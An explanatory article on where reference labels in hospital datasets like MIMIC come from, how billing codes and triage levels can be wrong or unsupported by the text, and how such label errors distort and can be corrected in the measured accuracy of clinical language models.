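# Label quality and clinician validation in hospital datasets used to evaluate clinical language models

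## Where the labels in hospital datasets come from

A clinical language model is a large language model used on medical text, for example to sort emergency patients by urgency or pick out the diagnoses in a hospital note. Researchers usually test such a model by giving it old patient records and comparing its answers with those already on file, which are called reference labels. The records form a retrospective dataset, meaning that hospital staff created them before the study, for patient care, billing or administration.

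Reference labels can be wrong, and in many datasets no clinician has gone back to check them. A low score may then reflect the model's mistakes, mistakes in the labels, or both, and a model can score well by reproducing a false label. In *From Triage to Discharge*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 papers on language processing in emergency departments and found that 24 relied on retrospective records. Only 11 of the 46 added any human judgement to the automatic scoring.

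### One visit, from triage to bill

A hypothetical 71-year-old man walks into the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with fever and shortness of breath. This example uses Beth Israel because its records make up MIMIC, a family of de-identified research databases that much clinical language research relies on.

A triage nurse asks a man some questions, takes his vital signs, records his chief complaint and gives him a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). According to *The triage table*, a page of the MIMIC database's documentation, level 2 covers high-risk situations and unstable vital signs, while level 3 covers patients with stable vital signs who need two or more resources, such as blood tests and an X-ray. The man's oxygen level is slightly low, and the nurse chooses 3. Her choice determines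 how soon a doctor sees him, and she makes it before any test results exist.

An emergency doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient. A radiologist writes the doctor a report describing a shadow at the base of the right lung that could be pneumonia. The doctor writes "pneumonia" and admits the patient. After the patient leaves the department, trained coders assign the emergency visit up to nine International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes for billing. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) stress in *MIMIC-IV-ED* that these codes cover only the emergency visit. The hospital stay has a separate set of codes.

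On the ward, an ultrasound on the second day shows the man's heart pumping weakly, and the team comes to think that heart failure explains most of his breathlessness. When he goes home, a ward doctor writes the discharge summary, which describes his stay, sets out the follow-up and lists the diagnoses in words, with acute heart failure first and "probable pneumonia" second.

*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes how an American hospital usually codes a stay. Technicians first check that the record is complete. A coder then reads it and picks a principal diagnosis, defined as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible" for the admission, and adds codes for other conditions that needed evaluation, treatment or extra nursing. Software often groups the codes into a payment category, and the billing department takes over. Coders, rather than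 clinicians, generally choose the codes, based on what clinicians wrote in the record.

Coders also follow rules that a doctor would not use to make a diagnosis. The current American rules are the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by CMS and NCHS, the federal agencies for public health insurance and health statistics. Coders followed earlier editions when they coded the stays in MIMIC. They assign a code based on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition, whatever clinical criteria the provider applied. For a hospital inpatient, the coder records a "probable" diagnosis as if it were established, so the man's probable pneumonia becomes pneumonia. If he had gone home from the emergency department with the same words in his notes, the outpatient rule would have required the coder to record his symptoms instead of pneumonia.

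The man's emergency visit is now coded as pneumonia, but his hospital stay has heart failure listed first, even though nobody has made a mistake.

### From records to a test set

MIMIC keeps these traces in separate modules, which researchers can join through shared patient identifiers. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of the collection, which covers 364,627 people seen between 2008 and 2022 and 546,028 hospital stays. Its hospital module holds laboratory results, prescriptions and the billed ICD codes, and another module covers intensive care. The curators deliberately did not clean the data, so that it would stay close to what a real hospital produces. The emergency module, MIMIC-IV-ED, adds about 425,000 emergency visits from 2011 to 2019, with triage levels and emergency codes. The free text is in the note module, which contains 331,794 discharge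 summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV-Note*, 2023).

Building a test from this data takes some programming but does not strictly require a clinician. To test whether a model can assign ICD codes, a researcher joins each discharge summary to the billed codes for the same stay, shows the model the summary, and treats the codes as the right answer. For a triage test, she shows the model the chief complaint and vital signs, uses the nurse's ESI level as the label, and drops the 6,987 visits (of 425,087) that have no level on file. For a diagnosis test, she has to cut the discharge summary off before the doctor names the diagnosis so that the model can't copy it.

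*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the path from bedside to prediction model into collection, extraction and preparation, and lists more than 40 problems along it. Each stage can widen the gap between the patient's actual state and the data. The guide covers tables, not free text, but a test set made of clinical notes goes through the same three stages.

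### Five origins of a reference label

The labels in a finished test set are usually just a column of values, so it helps to ask who or what assigned them.

- A label recorded during care is something staff wrote down while treating the patient, such as the nurse's ESI level or the ward doctor's discharge diagnosis.
- A label coded for billing is an ICD code that a coder chose after the patient had left.
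- A label extracted by rules comes from software that searches text for fixed patterns. A simple program might mark an X-ray report as positive whenever it finds "pneumonia" without "no" in front of it.
- A label generated by a language model is the output of a model that read the record.
- A label assigned by a clinician for the study comes from someone who read the record afterwards, in order to supply an answer for research.

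People often call the labels that clinicians assign for a study a gold standard, which here means reference labels that qualified people made or checked under a stated procedure. These labels can still be wrong. A silver standard is a set of labels that software or a model produced or corrected, with little or no expert checking. Billing codes fit neither term well because, although a trained person assigns them under a very detailed procedure, that procedure exists to describe a hospital stay for payment and statistics.

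*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) converted 300,720 MIMIC discharge summaries into tables, using fixed rules for simple sections such as the patient's destination at discharge and language models for complex ones such as past medical history. Three doctors compared samples of the output with the source text, except in sections handled by rules alone, and judged between 92.2% and 99.8% of items correct, depending on the section. These are good figures, but they only measure whether the output matches the note. If the ward doctor wrote down the wrong diagnosis and the software copied it, the item counts as correct.

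Much of software's appeal is its low cost. Schwethelm and colleagues processed the whole collection for under 1,900 euros. They count 511 notes in DiReCT, a set of MIMIC notes in which annotators marked by hand the findings that support a diagnosis, and 718 in CLIP, in which annotators marked tasks to do after discharge.

### Four faults

A label can let a test down in four ways, and each calls for a different repair.

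The most obvious label error is a wrong code. If a discharge summary describes type 2 diabetes but the coder enters the code for type 1, a model that answers "type 2" is marked wrong. It isn't always clear whether a code is wrong, however. O'Malley and colleagues note that one doctor may describe a stroke as an intracerebral hemorrhage and another as a cerebrovascular accident. Both are technically correct, but they lead to different codes. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* reports that in four public emergency departments in Tasmania, where clinicians assign the codes themselves, 66.8% of codes were accurate and only 4.3% were incorrect, which leaves more than a quarter somewhere in between.

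A label may also be true of the patient but unsupported by the text given to the model. For example, a nurse's note on the third day of a stay might mention a pressure ulcer, which a doctor confirms in a progress note and a coder then codes. If the discharge summary doesn't mention the ulcer, a model given only the summary could only guess that the patient had one. Coders work from the whole record, including operative reports, consultations and progress notes, while MIMIC's note module provides discharge summaries and radiology reports. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the de-identification software had removed some clinical terms as well as names.

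A separate problem arises when the label depends on later information. Suppose a woman arrives with vague stomach pain, and the model has to name the cause from her triage note. The label is "appendicitis", which a surgeon established the next day, but no doctor at triage could have been sure of it. Later information can also slip into the input. Srirag and colleagues observe that triage tests typically use notes or records containing facts that staff gathered after triage, which inflates apparent accuracy. MIMIC makes timing hard to check for some labels. Its *diagnoses_icd* table has five columns, none of them a date or time, so a code alone doesn't show on which day of the stay anyone first suspected the disease.

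Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Suppose a patient has heart failure and pneumonia, each serious enough to justify admission, and doctors treat both from the first hour. The coding guidelines allow either to be listed first when both equally meet the definition and nothing else determines the order. If the coder lists heart failure first and the model answers "pneumonia", the test records an error. Doctors can also disagree about a diagnosis. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, and they cite studies in which doctors agreed on the diagnosis only 57% of the time.

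A label error is a reference label that differs from what a careful clinician would conclude from the same evidence. If the evidence is the text given to the model, the pressure ulcer and appendicitis labels are both errors, even though both patients had the condition. Heart failure as the principal diagnosis is not a label error, because a careful clinician could well have chosen it. The problem in that case is that the scoring treats a single answer as the only correct one.

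### The basic measures

Suppose a test has 100 records and the reference labels mark 20 of them as pneumonia. A model flags 25 records, and 15 of them have that label.

Prevalence is the share of records with the condition, which is 20% here according to the labels. Accuracy is the share of all records on which the model's answer matches the label. The model correctly flagged 15 records and correctly left 70 unflagged, so its accuracy is 85%. Sensitivity, usually called recall in computer science, is the share of labelled cases that the model flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of records without the label that the model leaves unflagged, 70 of 80, or 87.5%. Precision is the share of flagged records that carry the label, 15 of 25, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67, and it falls quickly when either is low.

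All of these figures compare the model with the label, not with the patient's true condition. Researchers can use the same measures to check the labels, by treating a billing code as the answer and a careful chart review as the reference. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a systematic review, cites earlier work in which the sensitivity of codes for heart attack ranged from 36% to 94%, which means that at the low end the codes missed nearly two-thirds of heart attacks.

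### How old labels enter new benchmarks

Many benchmark builders reuse existing datasets with their labels, and few start from raw hospital records. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), for example, assembled 87 tasks from 59 clinical text datasets in nine languages and ran 95 language models on them. Its listed criteria required datasets to have authentic clinical text, access for other researchers and at least 200 samples, but did not include label quality.

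Wu and colleagues kept all the labels from their source datasets "without additional modification", to stay consistent with earlier work. Experts had annotated some of these datasets by hand, other labels came from structured hospital records, and the original creators had applied their own quality controls. Wu and colleagues name the lack of clinician re-annotation as a limitation and attribute it to the size of the collection, a reasonable explanation given that the test portion alone has 138,472 samples.

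Under this policy, any fault in a source dataset carries over to BRIDGE, and a fault may occasionally count twice. One task uses MedNLI, an English set of paired clinical statements in which the model judges whether one follows from the other. Another uses RuMedNLI, a full Russian translation of MedNLI, so if an original label is wrong, a model that answers correctly presumably loses a point in both languages.

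The overall score makes it even harder to see where the labels came from. It averages each model's main result over all 87 tasks, using accuracy for classification, F1 for extracting facts and a word-overlap measure for free text. A task with expert labels counts as much as one with labels from hospital databases. On tasks that ask for standard medical codes, results stayed around 15% even when the prompt included solved examples. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor knowledge of coding systems, which is plausible. But nobody re-examined the labels, so the benchmark can't show how much of the shortfall is due to the models and how much to errors in the labels.

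## How label errors change a measured accuracy

The effect of label errors on measured accuracy depends on how common they are and on whether the model makes mistakes on the same records. The simplest case is a test with two possible answers in which label errors and model errors are independent.

### Independent errors

Suppose a test asks whether each record shows pneumonia. The model gives the true answer on a share a of the records, and the reference labels are true on a share r. Assume also that the errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong on mislabelled and correctly labelled records.

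The test gives the model a point whenever its answer matches the label. This happens when both are right, on a share ar of the records. It also happens when both are wrong, on a share (1 − a)(1 − r), because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. So:

measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

For a model that is 95% accurate and labels that are 90% accurate, this gives a measured accuracy of 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. In a test of 1,000 records, the model answers 950 correctly, but 95 of those answers are marked wrong because the label is wrong. Another 5 answers are wrong but marked correct because the label contains the same mistake. The test therefore reports 140 errors, of which 95 are errors in the labels.

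The same formula can be written as (2r − 1)a + (1 − r), which makes it easier to see how label errors affect comparisons between models. Each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2r − 1 points to the score, or 0.8 of a point when r is 0.90. At that r, two models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%, so a five-point gap shrinks to four. With labels that are 75% accurate, the gap would halve, and with labels that are 50% accurate, every model would score 50%. As long as the labels are more than 50% accurate, the better model still scores higher on average, although detecting the smaller gap takes more records.

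A perfect model's measured accuracy equals the accuracy of the labels. If the labels are 90% accurate and a model scores 94% on a large test, the model's errors can't be independent of the labels' errors.

In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) examined how many noisily labelled records are worth one perfectly labelled record when testing a classifier. Assuming independent errors and a known rate of mislabelling, they found that the number can be "surprisingly low" at realistic error rates. A large test set with noisy labels can therefore be a decent substitute for a small, carefully labelled one, provided that the errors are independent and the mislabelling rate is known.

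### Shared errors

In hospital data, label errors and model errors may well not be independent. An ambiguous discharge summary can mislead both the coder and the model in the same way. Developers may also have fine-tuned the model on billing codes, which would teach it the coders' habits.

Let x be the share of records on which the model and the label are both wrong. At least one of them is wrong on a share (1 − a) + (1 − r) − x, so both are right on the remaining a + r − 1 + x. Adding the records on which they agree because both are wrong gives:

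measured accuracy = a + r − 1 + 2x

The overlap x can't be less than zero or more than the smaller of the two error rates. Measured accuracy can therefore lie anywhere from a + r − 1 to 1 − |a − r|, provided that a and r add up to at least 1. For the 95% model and the 90% labels, the range is 85% to 95%. If the errors are independent, the score is 86%, near the bottom of the range, because an accurate model and accurate labels rarely err together by chance. A relationship between the errors could therefore raise the score by up to 9 percentage points but lower it by at most 1.

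A worse model can score higher than a better one if it makes the same errors as the labels. If 100 of 1,000 records have wrong labels, a model that is 90% accurate scores 82% when its errors are independent of the label errors. A model that is 85% accurate makes 150 errors, but if these include all 100 label errors, it loses points only for the other 50. It then scores 95%, 13 points higher than the more accurate model.

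A reversal like this requires one model to share more of the labels' errors than the other does. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations of two medical tests, both judged against an imperfect reference. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other's did not.

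There is also evidence that rankings can survive a good deal of label error. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about the time and memory that computer code needs, deliberately corrupted reference labels and found that very few models changed rank, even with about 15% of the labels wrong. The paper points out that every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so much of the error cancels out in a comparison. Treating the label errors as separate for each model overstated the spread in the difference between two models by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

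That is reassuring for random label errors, such as typing mistakes. It is much less reassuring when a fine-tuned model is compared with a general one on billing codes, or when a language model wrote the labels and one of the models being compared is closely related to it.

### More than two answers

Triage has five levels and the ICD has thousands of codes, so a wrong model and a wrong label can now disagree with each other. Let c be the chance that their answers coincide when both are wrong. With independent errors:

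measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)c

In a yes-or-no test, c, the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong label, is 1. If wrong answers are spread evenly over k options, c is 1/(k − 1), or 1/4 for five triage levels. A model with 95% true accuracy, tested against labels that are 90% correct, then scores 85.6% instead of 86%, a negligible difference. Gaps between models shrink slightly less, to 0.875 of their true size instead of 0.8.

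The highest possible score is still 1 − |a − r|, but a model can now be wrong on the same hard records as the labels without scoring any higher for it. If the 85% accurate model is wrong on all 100 mislabelled records but its wrong answers all differ from the labels, it scores 85%. If its wrong answers all match the labels, it scores 95%.

Wrong answers are unlikely to be spread evenly across the options. A nurse who misjudges a level 2 patient is more likely to choose 3 than 5, and a model presumably is too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer on general multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another,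 with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used single models as the answer key, as in a silver standard made by a language model. Each key inflated the scores of less accurate models, in some cases especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of better models, whose right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. The test used exam-style questions rather than hospital records, so the overlap in mistakes may well be different on clinical text, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

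When there are many classes, a single figure for label accuracy also leaves out how often each class is confused with each of the others. Five triage levels allow 20 different confusions, each with its own rate. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) develops estimates of accuracy and of each type of confusion for tests with several classes, but someone must first supply a statistical model of how the labels go wrong.

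### Rare conditions

Label errors can greatly reduce a model's measured sensitivity while its measured accuracy stays high. Suppose 5% of patients have pneumonia, and the model and the labels each have 95% sensitivity and specificity. Suppose also that the model's errors are independent of the label errors, both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. The model's measured accuracy would be 90.5%, but its measured sensitivity would be only 50%, because half of the patients labeled as having pneumonia don't have it.

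In a set of 8,000 records, 400 patients have pneumonia and 7,600 do not. The labels correctly mark 380 of the 400 as positive, but also wrongly mark 5% of the 7,600, which is another 380. Half of the 760 positive labels are therefore false. A model flags 95% of the patients with correct positive labels (361) and 5% of those with false ones (19), or 380 out of 760. Its sensitivity measured against the labels is 50%, although it finds 95% of the real cases.

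The general formula is:

apparent sensitivity = [p × SeL × SeM + (1 − p)(1 − SpL)(1 − SpM)] / [p × SeL + (1 − p)(1 − SpL)]

Here p is the true prevalence, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and L and M stand for the labels and the model. The denominator counts all positive labels, true and false, and the numerator counts those that the model also flags. Sherwin (2022) derives this formula and its counterpart for specificity in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications Resulting from Use*. The work was prompted by a brain scan for a type of dementia, which researchers had tested against clinical criteria that were themselves only 83% sensitive.

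Keeping all four rates at 95% and changing only the prevalence gives these results:

| True prevalence | Share of positive labels that are false | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.9% | 19.5% | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 94.8% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 32.1% | 66.1% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 79.3% | 93.8% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

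The quality of the model and the labelling process doesn't change from row to row. A researcher who saw only the apparent sensitivities might conclude that the model can't recognise rare diseases. At 5% prevalence, label errors also lower the measured F1 from its true value of 0.66 to 0.50.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*. They were modelling a common practice in radiology, where a language model labels old X-ray or scan reports and researchers use those labels to test an image-reading model. Each run used 10,000 synthetic cases instead of real reports, with known true labels and a prevalence of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%. They varied the sensitivity and specificity of the language model's labels separately from 90% to 100%, in one-point steps.

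In the first scenario, the image-reading model was perfect. At 10% prevalence, with label sensitivity at 100%, lowering label specificity from 100% to 90% cut the model's apparent sensitivity from 100% to about 53%. Apparent specificity stayed above 98%. (The abstract gives the 53% figure for a label specificity of 95%, but the results section and the formula both give it for 90%. At 95%, apparent sensitivity is 69%.) At 30% prevalence, apparent sensitivity never fell below 79.4%. At 90% prevalence, the pattern reversed, and cases missed by the labels lowered apparent specificity to about 53% while apparent sensitivity stayed high.

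Chavoshi and colleagues then set the model's true sensitivity and specificity to 95%, at prevalences of 10% and 30%. For each combination of label rates, they calculated a best and a worst case, in which the model and the labels agree as much or as little as possible, and ran 5,000 random trials. At 10% prevalence, labels with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity gave the widest range. The model's apparent sensitivity could range from 63% to 100%, and would be 65% if its errors were independent of the label errors.

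When label specificity fell below 95%, measured sensitivity was lower than the model's true sensitivity even in the best case, where the model's errors overlap with the label errors as much as possible. With 1,000 sick patients among 10,000, labels with 94% specificity wrongly mark 540 healthy people as sick, while the model wrongly flags only 450. At least 90 of the mislabeled people therefore count as cases the model missed. At 30% prevalence, the same happened when label specificity fell below 93%.

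Raising label specificity from 90% to 100% narrowed the uncertainty in the model's sensitivity by as much as 24 points, while the same improvement in label sensitivity narrowed it by at most 6. Further runs at 10% prevalence, with true model rates of 90% and 98%, showed the same pattern. Someone with limited time to check labels for a rare finding should probably start with the positive ones.

Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that label errors are likely to make measured accuracy underestimate true accuracy under realistic conditions. But their random trials drew the model's errors and the labels' errors independently, as they acknowledge, and this independence lowers measured scores. The trials also covered only yes-or-no labels.

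*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a hypothetical example in which shared errors make a new test look more accurate than it is. The reference test misses half of all typhoid cases but has no false positives, and the new test detects 80% of cases. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's apparent sensitivity is also 80%. If their results among patients with typhoid have a correlation of 0.4, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%. The same could happen in a hospital dataset if coders recorded only the obvious pneumonias and the model also found those easiest to detect.

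When a test and its reference share errors, the test's measured accuracy can still be too low. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues calculated the effect for a test and a reference that both have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and whose errors have a moderate positive dependence. Measured sensitivity was too low at low prevalence and too high at high prevalence, and the reverse was true of specificity. When a condition is rare, false positive labels can lower measured sensitivity by more than the shared errors raise it.

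### Correcting for known error rates

If r is known and the errors are independent, the first formula can be run backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + r − 1) / (2r − 1)

A measured 86% with 90% accurate labels gives 0.76 / 0.80, which is the original 95%. Epidemiologists have long used a more general version to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*:

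true prevalence = (observed share of positives + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that is no better than chance. Dividing by a small number magnifies any uncertainty in the estimate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Researchers who correct a model's score face the same difficulty, since their label error rates usually come from a modest sample of records that clinicians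 have relabelled.

Sensitivity and specificity need a separate correction. In one of Sherwin's examples, the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, and a new test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. Correction raises the test's values to 91% and 86%. Sherwin then applies the correction to the same test results, assuming a reference sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 90%. The paper gives the corrected specificity as 100%, but the formula yields 101.5%. Such impossible values arise when the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

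Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested two published corrections on simulated data. The correction by Staquet and colleagues, which is equivalent to Sherwin's, recovered the true values when errors were independent, but could give impossible results when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. The correction attributed to Brenner performed poorly throughout. Sherwin suspects that Brenner's equations were misread, because they predict apparent rates from true ones, and using them as a correction would distort the figures a second time. The formulas support this explanation. In one clinical dataset, the Brenner method lowered an apparent sensitivity of 65% to 50%, while the Staquet method raised it to 89%.

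Both methods failed when the errors of the test and the reference were clearly correlated. In the ranking example, for instance, the 85% accurate model shared every label error and scored 95%, which the correction raises to an impossible 106%. If the model shared only half of the label errors, it would score 85%, its true accuracy, and the correction would raise this to a plausible but wrong 94%. Knowing r isn't enough to prevent this, because the overlap x is still unknown.

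Mistakes by an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's answer matches the reference label, distort scores much as wrong labels do. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the judge's error rates estimated from answers that people have also graded. In the paper's example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. If that judge passes 30% of a model's answers, bringing the corrected score's confidence interval under ten points takes about 200 human-graded examples.

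A judge's error rates can differ between models, so correcting every model's score with the same rates can make a comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared error rates on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected scores from two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that firmly excluded a tie. The correction failed because both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

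Fiedler also tried a method that uses separate human-graded answers for each model. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the real gap. The equivalent for clinical labels is to have clinicians check a sample of records, then compare each model's answers directly with their conclusions. Evaluators can then measure in the sample how much a model's errors overlap with the labels' errors, rather than assuming they don't.

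## Billing codes as labels for discharge summaries

Correcting a model's score requires an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. That estimate is hard to get for billing codes because a coder can consult the patient's whole chart, while a model tested on MIMIC usually gets only the discharge summary.

### The chart and the summary

For *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (2026), Dai, Li and colleagues consulted coders at a medical center in Taiwan, where coding one hospital stay takes 22 minutes on average. The coders start with the discharge diagnosis, then turn most often to the medical history, operation note, pathology report and course of treatment. MIMIC-IV's public notes don't include separate operation notes or pathology reports, so many of its codes have no support in the text that researchers can use, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues point out in *From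 Documents to Spans* (2026).

Suppose a woman is admitted for bowel surgery, and a doctor records her anemia from blood loss only in a progress note. Like the pressure ulcer described earlier, the anemia is correctly coded but missing from the discharge summary.

The discharge summary lists gout, hypertension, chronic kidney disease and asthma. Nobody evaluated or treated the gout during the stay, so the coder follows the rules and leaves it out. She replaces the ordinary hypertension code with the ICD-10 code that combines hypertension and chronic kidney disease. She overlooks the asthma, although nurses gave the patient an inhaler every day. A model that lists gout, ordinary hypertension and asthma gets three false positives, but only the missing asthma code is the coder's mistake.

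A mismatch between the codes and the summary therefore does not prove that a code is wrong. Someone would have to check the rest of the chart, and most of its notes are missing from MIMIC-IV.

Discharge summaries almost never contain evidence for some codes. *ShifaMind*, a 2026 paper on a coding model, starts from MIMIC-IV's 50 most frequent codes but replaces three of them. Two give the place where an injury or other event occurred, and the third records contact with COVID-19. The paper's reasons are that discharge notes lack reliable evidence for these codes and that F1 on them was close to zero in early experiments. The first is a good reason, but the second is riskier because removing codes that models get wrong makes any test easier.

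### A first search for missing codes

In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) looked for conditions that coders had missed. MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the database, covers intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012 and uses the older ICD-9 codes. Searle and colleagues estimated that two coders would need about 115 weeks and $316,000 to recode all 52,726 admissions, so they used software instead.

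About 92% of the discharge summaries have a section that lists the discharge diagnoses. The team ran MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms and links them to standard concepts, on this section alone. They limited the search to the 400 most frequent codes and compared the results with the codes on file. They counted any diagnosis that MedCAT found but that had no matching code on file as a possible omission.

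The team first reviewed 4,000 cases in which a code was on file but MedCAT had not found the diagnosis. The review produced only 864 new terms to train MedCAT on, which suggests that most of these codes came from elsewhere in the chart or were wrong. The team then retrained MedCAT, and a PhD student in medical informatics and a qualified coder checked up to ten of its predictions for each code. They marked 95.5% of 1,588 predictions as correct where the code was on file, and 87.9% of 1,580 where it was not. They agreed well, with Cohen's kappas of 0.85 and 0.80. The team dropped the codes that failed this check.

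Among the ten most frequent codes, the share of cases that appeared to be missing ranged from 0 to 35%. Ordinary hypertension, the most frequent code, had 3,312 apparently missing cases (16%). Longer lists of diagnoses had more possible omissions (correlation 0.50). Searle and colleagues attribute this to coders working under time pressure on complicated cases, although the software can also flag more omissions when the list is longer.

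The 35% figure for MIMIC's codes is not a measured error rate, because the two reviewers checked whether MedCAT had matched a term to the right code, not whether the coding rules called for that code. The woman's hypertension would have counted as an omission, even though her coder had correctly used the combined code. Searle and colleagues suspect a similar problem with septicemia, where coders may have chosen a more specific code than MedCAT did. But the search covered only one section of the summary, so it would have missed uncoded conditions mentioned elsewhere. Searle and colleagues say a rigorous measurement would require double-blind manual coding.

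### Professional coders start again

For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired two professional coders to recode a small part of MIMIC-III, 302 hospital stays, from scratch, using all the eligible notes in each chart. The coders assigned ICD-10 codes and highlighted a passage to support each one, and software translated the codes into ICD-9. The coders could also see the original codes, and if they still hadn't accounted for one at the end, they could go back to the chart and look for it.

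The two coders began with the same three charts. At first, their agreement was only 0.53 by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Some of the disagreement was trivial, because they had highlighted the same finding in different places. They also differed on symptoms and external causes of injury, which some coders leave out because billing doesn't depend on them. After they reviewed each other's work, agreement rose to 0.97.

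The original records had 5,250 codes for these stays, and the new coders confirmed 2,370 of them, or 45.1%. They also added about 3.5 codes per stay that the original coders had not assigned.

The coders could not confirm more than half of the original codes, but some of these may be correct. Cheng and colleagues point out that over 37% of the stays have no operation notes, so the coders couldn't confirm many of the procedure codes. These procedure codes account for 33% of the unconfirmed codes. Leaving them out raises the confirmed share to about 55%, so about 45% of the remaining codes are still unconfirmed.

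Cheng and colleagues' other explanation is that coding rules had changed since the original coding, but they say they can't verify this without knowing how the original coders worked. Translation between the two code systems may also have caused some mismatches, since about a quarter of the translations were approximate or had several possible results. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier project that re-annotated 508 discharge summaries and also found low agreement with MIMIC's codes.

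By these counts, the new coders would have a precision of 69%, a recall of 45% and an F1 of 55% on a typical benchmark, which uses the original codes as reference labels. A coding model that Cheng and colleagues trained on about 47,000 MIMIC-III stays reached an F1 of about 58% in development tests. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can match this hospital's codes about as well as an experienced coder can, partly by learning the hospital's habits.

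Discharge summaries supplied 87.3% of the passages that MDACE's coders highlighted as evidence. This figure may overstate how complete the summaries are, because it covers only codes for which the coders found evidence, and they generally stopped looking once they had enough. MDACE's final code lists also keep the original codes that the coders couldn't confirm. Only confirmed codes come with a passage, so researchers who want checked labels have to select the codes that have one.

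### Language models as checkers

Software can now check far more codes than a team of coders could. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, search MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a passage supporting each of 1,765,371 code assignments. The model found a passage for 78.2% of them, found none for 20.6%, and gave unusable answers for the rest. But when a model graded the initial library of passages, only 77% fully supported their codes, including details such as which side of the body was affected.

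The result also depends on how much information the checker has. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis in the emergency department, used a language model to compare 242,729 emergency codes with the data available at admission. Roughly a third were supported, a third partially supported and a third unsupported. The benchmark leaves the unsupported codes out of its scoring.

Abu Dayeh, Jabeen and Beyan (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM Validation of MIMIC-IV ICD Labels*, used DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight language model, to check the labels on 10,000 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with five to ten diagnosis codes each. For each code, DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the summary supported it, quoted the evidence and could suggest a better code from the same category. The researchers also retrained coding models on the checked labels.

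This produced three sets of labels. The first had the original codes, the second kept only the codes that DeepSeek-V3 judged supported, and the third replaced some of those supported codes with DeepSeek-V3's suggestions. Abu Dayeh and colleagues trained six established coding models separately on each set, in 18 training runs, and tested each model on held-out summaries with the same kind of labels.

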